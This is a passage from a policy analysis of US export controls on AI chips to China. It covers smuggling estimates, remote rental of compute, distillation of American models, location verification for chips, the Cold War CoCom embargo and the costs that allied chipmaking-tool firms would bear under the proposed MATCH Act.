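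A chip ban can slow a company down without stopping it, which is what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility. It argues that either DeepSeek succeeded without restricted American chips, in which case China doesn't need them, or it obtained them illegally, in which case the ban failed.

Both sides could be right, because China's chip industry can grow faster even while China has fewer chips. Suppose China makes 0.88 million H100-equivalents this year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. Without controls, it would also import three million a year, fewer than exporters applied to send, and its own output would grow by 50% a year. With controls, it would import none, but its output would double every year.

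| Year | Supply that year, with controls (millions) | Supply that year, without controls (millions) | Total so far, with controls (millions) | Total so far, without controls (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 13.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 | 26.6 |

In this example, exclusion speeds up the industry from the start, but China still gets fewer new chips each year than it would without controls until the fourth year. Doubling every year is a generous assumption while memory is so scarce. If controls raised growth only from 50% to 60%, China's yearly supply would stay lower until the seventh year. But if Beijing would have kept most of the imports out anyway, China loses few chips to the controls and the critics have the stronger argument.

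The most useful evidence would come from Beijing letting Chinese developers buy H200s freely. If orders for Huawei's chips then held up, denial of foreign chips could not be what sustains the domestic industry, whereas a collapse in orders would show that the protected market matters a great deal. Beijing's own import restrictions have so far prevented a clean test.

Bernstein's comparison is inconclusive because governments tend to control the most difficult technologies, where progress would be slow anyway. Researchers could also compare products that are about equally hard to make, only some of which the United States controls. CXMT's yields would be a more direct test. If they approach those of SK Hynix within a year or two of the first commercial sales, the customers it gained from the HBM restriction will have helped it considerably. If they stay near 25% through 2028, the shortage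 will have done more to hold back Chinese AI chips than to build a competitor.

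## Smuggling, rented computing and copied models

Chinese developers don't have to wait for domestic memory to improve. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China, data centres abroad rent out the same chips, and a developer with enough accounts can train its own model on an American model's answers. All three weaken a regime that relies on denying China technology, though to different degrees.

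### How many chips reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote the first of the two main estimates for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they used open sources and a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

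Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting point to diverted or missing chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the true figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute and three quarters of what it expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

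Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI found in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but trade records also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, as Anthropic notes. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

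The US government charged 17 people in six investigations between President Trump's return to office and November, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The government was also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, but had not announced any charges. Prosecutors subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*).

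The American cases resemble one another, though charges do not prove guilt. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate and goods that passed through Southeast Asia. Checking only the first buyer would miss much of this trade. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

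### Checking where a chip is

Suppliers could find missing chips sooner if they could verify the chips' locations. The location checks in Belfield's proposal rely on the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a coded message and gets the right reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. All of mainland China is farther than that. A slow reply proves little, since networks are often slow. If a chip stops replying, the supplier has reason to question the customer but no proof of where the chip is.

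Location checks on chips wouldn't require China's cooperation. Nvidia and a few other designers would have to build in the checks, and data centre owners would have to keep their chips connected. But the checks can't locate chips that smugglers have already taken into China and disconnected. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, which would make the checks compulsory.

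Host governments can help with simpler measures. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare those figures with the chips they find on site. The American inspectors who follow up such leads are short of money. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts their budget with the hundreds of millions of dollars in chips in these cases.

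### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. Until November 2026 American law mostly allowed this because it covered the sale of chips, not their remote use. BIS now says that some cases already required a licence, for instance where one Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims contestable.

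The November rule requires a licence above about 750 H100s, even for chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for data centres run by American firms. Exporters must keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

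BIS applies the threshold to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so the rule doesn't limit how much a Chinese company rents in total. Many small, unconnected sites would be of little use for training a frontier model, which needs thousands of chips working together, but they could run a finished model for customers.

It is too early to know how well the rule works or whether its legal basis will hold. Enforcement also depends on other countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that enforcing the rule would involve monitoring data centres across Southeast Asia and in Japan, and that restricting China's access would always be "a matter of degrees and effort".

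A rented chip is much better for a safety regime than a smuggled one, because the data centre's operator knows who is using it and how heavily, and can cut the customer off. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks the US government can't know how China uses its compute. A regime that wanted to supervise large training runs might therefore let Chinese companies rent chips on condition that they tested their models. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China would refuse, even if this pushed some companies towards smuggled chips that nobody supervises. The November rule could support either policy, because BIS can attach conditions to a licence or deny it.

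### Copying models through their answers

Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, so nothing has to be shipped. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development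 strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Their joint advisory also specified which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

American companies had been making such accusations for some time. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In September Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 user requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, which is closer to unauthorised reselling than to distillation.

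China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies used it covertly on their competitors' models. The accusers also have an interest in the dispute, since some are commercial rivals of the Chinese developers and others are agencies of a rival government.

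Chinese developers probably distilled American models, but it is harder to say how much they gained. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. It adds that DeepSeek might have picked up OpenAI's know-how through distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

American developers would have to do most of the work of preventing distillation, by verifying customers, looking for accounts that act together, and warning one another. They can't prevent it entirely while they sell to the public, because the answers a copier needs are the same ones customers pay for. Selling only to vetted customers would be safer but cost them revenue. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal, and argues that chip controls also help, because distillation takes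 a good deal of compute.

The US government has so far done more to condemn distillation than to punish it. According to TechRadar, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. A House committee also unanimously approved a bill against distillation. But by mid-September the administration had not sanctioned or blacklisted any Chinese company for it. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers.

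Beijing has its own reason to act against some of these channels. Chinese merchants resell access to Claude through servers abroad, so whatever users type leaves the country with each request. Lyu Yizhou, a Shanghai lawyer cited by NDTV, thinks this could lead to targeted crackdowns. Such crackdowns would help American developers even if the Chinese government never admitted that distillation was a problem.

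### Why published weights are different

Customs officers can seize the next shipment of smuggled chips, and a developer can close the next fraudulent account. No similar measure works once a developer, whether Chinese or American, has published a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy, including criminals. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

Distillation can add to this problem. If a developer copies dangerous abilities from a closed American model and then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can use those abilities without the American company's supervision. The copy may also have weaker safeguards from the start. Anthropic cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

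Governments would have to act before a model's weights are published, by requiring tests of its most dangerous abilities and forbidding publication if it fails. A club could impose this on its own companies, but only Beijing could impose it on Chinese ones. Washington is not moving in this direction. It has dropped its export control on certain model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

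Chinese developers may limit the spread of dangerous abilities for commercial reasons, even though regulation hasn't made them do so. Anthropic says they seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed, which would also prevent foreign institutes from downloading and testing those models.

### How much leakage a regime could bear

A club that needs only to stay ahead can bear a surprising amount of smuggling. Suppose smuggled chips make up a share x of the rival's compute. Without them, the leader's advantage in compute would be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − x). By the earlier formula for converting compute into time, the smuggling therefore costs the leader

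ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(gh) years,

where g is the yearly improvement in algorithms and h the yearly growth in compute. The table uses g = 3 and h = 4.2, as before. The shares in the last three rows follow from Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips and the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that its figures imply China got by other means.

| Smuggled share of China's compute | Lead lost, in months |
|---|---|
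| 10% | 0.5 |
| 20% (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 1 |
| 33% (median) | 2 |
| 57% (high end) | 4 |

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to these losses. Even so, distillation probably reduces the American lead more than smuggling. If it closes half the gap between American and Chinese models, as the Institute for Progress estimates, it shortens that lead by about six months. A club with a limited enforcement budget might gain more by protecting its models than by trying to stop chip smuggling, although smuggled chips also help Chinese developers to distil.

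A constant amount of smuggling would also matter less over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If smugglers moved the same amount of computing power every year, their share of the world's new supply would fall by about 60% a year.

A far smaller amount of smuggling could defeat a cap on training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 40,000 H100s running at full speed for a month, which is less than 0.2% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Even if the chips were idle two thirds of the time, diverting about half a percent of Nvidia's output would be enough for one secret run of that size. The smuggler would still have to gather the chips in one place and power them without anyone noticing, so a regime that enforced a cap would need good inspections as well as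 a good registry. A regime that tried to keep a dangerous model from criminals would fail if anyone published the model. Smuggling, rented computing and copied models would hardly affect a regime that only required its members to use common tests.

The leaks also show that China's companies still want what the club controls. People risk prosecution to supply them, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But a club would have to bargain with Beijing, which has been restricting imports of the H200 while its companies look for better chips elsewhere. Companies also don't have to accept safety conditions for chips they get illegally. Better enforcement would therefore make an offer of chips with such conditions more attractive to them, but Washington has not made one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia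 Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts its access to frontier compute.

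## CoCom: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

Western governments have jointly withheld technology from a rival power before. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members argued for most of that time about which goods to withhold and who should bear the lost sales, but they kept the committee going until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

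### A gentlemen's agreement with three lists

CoCom began work in January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg as members. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. The members signed no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that anyone had ever put the agreement in writing. Secrecy suited several European governments, which might have had to leave if forced to defend the embargo in public.

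The members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. They seldom disagreed about the first two. The industrial list covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members banned the export of some of these goods, set quotas for others, and allowed the rest on condition that the exporting country kept track of how the buyer used them.

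A company that wanted to sell a banned item had to ask its own government, which took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the sale by objecting. Members rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American companies made 419 of the requests, largely because they led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

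CoCom had no power to punish anyone. Each government applied the lists through its own laws and prosecuted its own exporters. A government could even cite its national interest and allow a sale that the others had refused, though a State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. Members probably complied because they had agreed to so little. The embargo list grew to 285 items during the Korean War, but members had cut it to 118 by July 1958. This is close to what Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties would predict, with obligations mild enough that no member gained much by leaving.

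### What held the members together

At first, the United States could use aid to secure western Europe's cooperation. In 1949 it gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while western Europe's total trade with eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted another 39 years, so aid alone cannot explain its survival.

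Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* attributes effective cooperation in CoCom largely to American leadership. OTA also thought that American interest held the group together, but found that Washington often led badly. Members were supposed to decide on a request within 18 days, and the United States missed the deadline more often than any other member. In 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He changed his mind the next year, but a French firm got the contract. Allies often suspected that Washington was delaying their sales to help American companies.

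CoCom's members also had their own reasons to stay. None of them wanted to arm the Soviet Union. Japan could cite the embargo list to refuse Soviet or Chinese requests for ships or aircraft it did not want to sell. German and French companies had purely commercial reasons to watch their foreign competitors for violations, and did so. An AI club could use this kind of rivalry, since a developer that pays for safety tests has a commercial reason to report a competitor that skips them.

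### The stricter embargo on China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members agreed to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. In 1952 they set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom). The gap between the two embargoes, called the China differential, widened in 1954 when members shortened the Soviet list. British officials thought it farcical to refuse China goods that they could sell to Russia, according to *Trade with China* (The Press, 1957).

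During the embargo, China's trade shifted heavily toward the Eastern bloc. According to a 1950s book review republished in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2026), the bloc's share rose from a quarter in 1950 to three quarters in 1953, while China's total trade grew from $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Trade with the bloc therefore grew more than sevenfold, while trade with everyone else fell from about $900 million to $750 million. Much of this would have happened anyway, because China had just allied itself with Moscow. But Britain noticed its own losses, as exports to China from Britain and Hong Kong fell from $288 million in 1951 to $104 million in 1952. In a Commons debate reported in Hansard (1957), one speaker warned that the Eastern bloc could end up with 80% of the work of industrialising China.

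Members soon found ways around the rules. Exceptions for embargoed goods going to China rose from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956, according to Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (1957). The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) reports that China also applied pressure by withholding coal and iron ore from Japan to make Tokyo drop the controls, and by paying extra for rubber from places outside ChinCom.

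John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had warned Harold Macmillan that "the entire cooperative structure" would collapse if Britain acted alone (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The members negotiated for three weeks in May 1957. France proposed phasing out the differential within a year. The United States offered to free many goods if members tightened controls on the rest. It later supported a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc (Hansard).

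Dulles was wrong about the collapse. The other allies also dropped the differential that year, and CoCom continued with one set of controls for both countries. The United States kept its own complete embargo on China, although President Eisenhower admitted in June that he saw little advantage in the differential, according to an editors' note to the *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*.

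The CIA estimated that China would save about $35 million a year, roughly 8% of its spending on imports from outside the Soviet bloc, if every member except the United States ended the extra controls on exports to China. Most of the saving would come from cheaper transport and from no longer paying a premium for restricted goods. The extra controls had made these goods more expensive for China but had mostly failed to keep them out.

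### Two pipeline disputes

The worst quarrels began when the United States wanted tighter controls than other CoCom members would accept. In 1962 it tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipes for the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to eastern Europe. It expected Britain to refuse in CoCom, so it took the matter to NATO. West Germany gave in and made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the decision, and Italy and Japan kept selling. According to OTA, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

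Twenty years later the dispute was over a 3,000-mile pipeline from Siberia, which would bring 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year to western Europe. President Reagan banned American companies from supplying it in December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law. European manufacturers were building the pipeline's compressors, but they needed rotors designed by America's General Electric. One French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors under licence. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies with such licences and to the overseas subsidiaries of American firms. The table draws on Hardt and Gold (1982), in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, and on the Congressional Research Service (1982).

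| Country | Soviet gas it expected to buy each year, in billion cubic metres | Companies with orders or licences at risk |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 10.5 | Mannesmann, AEG-Kanis |
| France | 8 | Creusot-Loire, Alsthom-Atlantique |
| Italy | 8.5, if its government approved | Nuovo Pignone |
| Britain | None | John Brown |

Soviet orders for this and other gas pipelines could be worth $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, when European heavy industry was short of work. Nearly 20% of people in Clydebank, the Scottish town where John Brown operated, were unemployed. The British government complained in the House of Lords that the United States was still selling grain to Moscow while asking its allies to give up their contracts (Hansard (1982)). Europeans were angriest that the ban applied to companies outside the United States and to contracts already signed, according to the CIA's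 *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982).

Their governments told companies to deliver anyway. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms from obeying the American rules. In August a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, and the United States cut off the manufacturers, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, from American goods and technology (*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S* (1982)). Six turbines left Glasgow in September, despite an American threat to impose the same penalty on John Brown (Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982)).

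Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for the allies' agreement to work on common policies for energy, credit and high-technology exports. He wrote to Thatcher that he expected those policies to affect Soviet behaviour more than the American sanctions had (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982). The Soviet Union completed the pipeline. Washington had predicted a delay of up to two years, but Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the Senate that the embargo was unlikely to cause a significant one.

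Washington got some of the tighter controls it wanted. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it persuaded the allies to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, according to a later National Academies study. The allies were willing to restrict advanced technology with military uses, but they refused to give up trade in gas and steel pipes to damage the Soviet economy.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

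In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines with computer controls from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter and so harder to track. CoCom banned their sale, so the exporters described them to their governments as simpler models. A man who had worked for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in 1985, and the story became public in 1987.

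Nobody defended this sale the way European governments had defended the pipeline. Toshiba had far more to lose in the United States than its subsidiary had earned from Moscow, and its chairman and president resigned. The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and increased the penalties for breaking its export law. Kongsberg closed its trading business. The US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products, but many American companies that depended on Toshiba's components lobbied against the ban. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and excluded both parent companies from American government contracts for the same period.

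It is hard to say how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The case is clearer evidence of a weakness in enforcement. Japan and Norway both supported the ban, but their officials relied on what the exporters told them. An AI club that left inspections to its members would have the same weakness, and a false description of a training run would be harder to detect than a false description of a milling machine, because the machine has to pass through a port.

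CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. Many kept its restrictions in their national laws until its much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took over in 1996.

### What the embargo achieved

CoCom's effect should be easiest to see in computers, which were among the goods it controlled most closely. In the late 1960s the Soviet government gave up several of its own designs in favour of machines compatible with IBM's System/360. IBM had announced the original in 1964, and the Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s. By that measure the Soviet Union was seven or eight years behind, in an industry where a new generation arrived every few years. Copying gave Soviet engineers access to IBM's software, but they could start on a new machine only after IBM had introduced the one they were to copy.

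To measure how much of that seven- or eight-year lag the embargo caused, one would have to know how far behind the Soviet Union would have been if it could have bought whatever it wanted. OTA put a similar question to officials in Europe and Japan, who said that without CoCom things would be different, "but not much". This answer suited them because they wanted fewer restrictions, but their reasons were plausible. The Soviet Union had little to sell in exchange for Western technology, and its bureaucracy was difficult to deal with. A computer executive told OTA that he would have turned down an offer to build a machine in Sverdlovsk even if CoCom had not existed.

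Soviet industry also lagged in goods that nobody embargoed, such as cars and household appliances. But it kept up in rockets and nuclear weapons, where Western controls were strictest, because the government gave those programmes the best people and almost unlimited money. This suggests that the embargo mattered less than how the Soviet state used its resources. Defenders of CoCom could reply that a command economy was bad at making computers and would have needed to buy them. In that case the embargo made an existing weakness worse, but its effect is impossible to measure separately from that weakness.

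Smuggling also reduced whatever effect CoCom had. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the Bruchhausen case, in which smugglers supplied semiconductor technology from 1977 to 1980, and a diversion of American VAX computers in 1983. East Germany's secret trading organisation ran 180 front companies in the West and bought embargoed technology as part of its business.

The embargo also became harder to maintain as the Soviet Union caught up. The CIA gave three reasons why CoCom's controls had loosened by 1979: Soviet factories had learned to make some of the embargoed goods, more countries outside CoCom could supply such goods, and members wanted the trade.

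### How far the comparison goes

CoCom's members gave up little trade by today's standards. Even the $214 million of exceptions they approved in 1977 would be only a little over $1 billion in today's money, about half of what Nvidia earned from sales of the H200 and related chips to China in a single quarter of 2026. CoCom came under the most strain when communist countries could place large orders or supply something members needed, as with coal and iron ore in the 1950s and gas in 1982. China can do both, as a large customer for chipmaking equipment and the main refiner of rare earths. CoCom's members could not agree to give up a gas pipeline even when they faced Soviet armies in Germany, so a similar alliance today should expect more trouble over goods that are worth more.

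A modern club's task is also easier because only ASML can sell China an EUV machine. An embargo on something that many countries can make is a weakest-link good, because the buyer needs only one willing seller. CoCom's members believed that the Soviet Union could nearly always find another supplier, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland made some of the goods on the lists. A chokepoint is useful, however, only if the government with authority over it agrees with the policy. The United States had one in 1982, in General Electric's rotors, but a French company already had the technology and its government was willing to let it deliver.

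CoCom is less informative about whether such a club could make AI safer, because its purpose was military advantage. The Soviet Union could not have got the restrictions lifted by running its nuclear reactors more safely, so the embargo gave it no reason to try. CoCom's members gave up some exports but remained free to make better computers, weapons and submarines as fast as they could. A club meant to slow down AI would have to ask its members to hold back their own technology, which CoCom never did.

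## Which allies pay for today's chip controls

CoCom's members resisted Washington hardest when an export control threatened large orders, and orders for chipmaking machines are among the largest that allied companies now get from China. American lawmakers want the Netherlands and Japan to give up much of their remaining sales of these machines to China. In late November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A club that denied chips to China for the sake of AI safety would need the same governments to agree.

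### Sales, retaliation and fear

An ally that joins an export control loses sales and risks retaliation in return for whatever security it thinks it gains from a weaker Chinese chip industry. Suppose the United States values a joint control at 10, the Netherlands values it at 1, and each would lose 3 by joining. Together they would gain 11 and lose 6, but the Netherlands would refuse unless the United States paid it at least 2. If the Dutch thought the control had only an even chance of lasting long enough to do any good, their expected gain would fall to 0.5 and they would want at least 2.5.

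Lost sales are the easiest cost to estimate. ASML expects revenue of €44–45 billion in 2026, with about 20% of it, or €8.9 billion, coming from China, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). China's share was 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). Total revenue that year was only €32.7 billion, so sales to China were about €9.5 billion, and the expected fall is much smaller than the drop in share suggests.

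The revenue a new rule puts at risk is China's share of a company's revenue multiplied by the fraction of its Chinese sales that the rule would cover. JPMorgan analysts estimate that the MATCH Act, now before Congress, would cut ASML's revenue by about 10% and its earnings per share by about 12% (Pascoe, 2026). Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) dates the revenue loss to 2028. If China still accounts for 20% of ASML's revenue then, the estimate implies that ASML would lose half of its Chinese sales.

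Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Japan's Tokyo Electron and America's Applied Materials depend on China more than ASML does. In their 2025 financial years, China supplied roughly 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and roughly 30% of Applied Materials'. The table shows the same calculation for all three companies.

| Company | China's share of revenue | Loss if a rule covers a quarter of that | Loss if it covers half |
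|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (2026 forecast) | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Applied Materials (2025) | About 30% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Tokyo Electron (2025) | About 40% | 10% | 20% |

The same rule would cover a different part of each company's business. American law already bars Applied Materials from some sales that its foreign competitors can still make, so a rule binding everyone would reduce its sales by less than the table implies. Applied Materials would also stop losing those customers to Japanese firms. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill's Senate sponsors want to "level the global playing field".

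ASML might lose less than its row implies, because it expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand (ASML, 2026). It may be able to sell machines meant for Chinese factories in Taiwan or South Korea instead, if buyers there want those models. But it can't find other customers for repairs to machines that are already in China.

Retaliation would also hit some countries harder than others. ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, according to TrendForce. Germany is exposed through Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with essential parts.

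Allies also differ in how much they fear China. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that Europeans suspect Washington of being too accommodating to Moscow. Taiwan has the most to fear from a stronger Chinese military. Its government added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, although Huawei had once been among the best customers of Taiwan's chipmakers. South Korea worries first about North Korea, and its two big memory companies own large plants in China.

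### How the allies came to have controls

The Netherlands first yielded to American pressure over EUV machines. SMIC had ordered one from ASML, and it contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine. This account comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which uses it to argue that presidents can get what they want from allies without new laws. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

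The American controls of October 2022 left Japanese and Dutch companies free to make sales that American toolmakers had lost. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding in Washington but never published it. That July Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China. In September the Dutch began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. Because each government wrote its own rules, it could tell Beijing and its voters that it had decided independently.

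Washington went further that October by claiming authority over two older ASML models. In September 2024 the Dutch updated their rules and took over the licensing of both. Three months later the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment from many countries, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable controls. South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. An ally could therefore spare its exporters from American controls by adopting its own, even if these were somewhat weaker.

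The 2022 controls were a problem for South Korea because they would have stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from bringing new equipment to their memory factories in China. Washington gave the two companies a one-year waiver and made it open-ended in 2023. It withdrew the waiver at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual approvals, which give little security to companies that plan factories ten years ahead.

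### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would replace this bargaining with a deadline. Allies that make important chipmaking tools would have a fixed period to adopt controls with the same practical effect as America's. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the text a House committee considered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

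| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Equipment | Every immersion DUV machine, several etching and deposition tools, and others that officials identify | "Key chokepoint" tools that officials identify, with a minimum list |
| Sales to listed Chinese factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
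| Servicing in those factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Foreign-owned plants already in China | Largely exempt | Largely exempt |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

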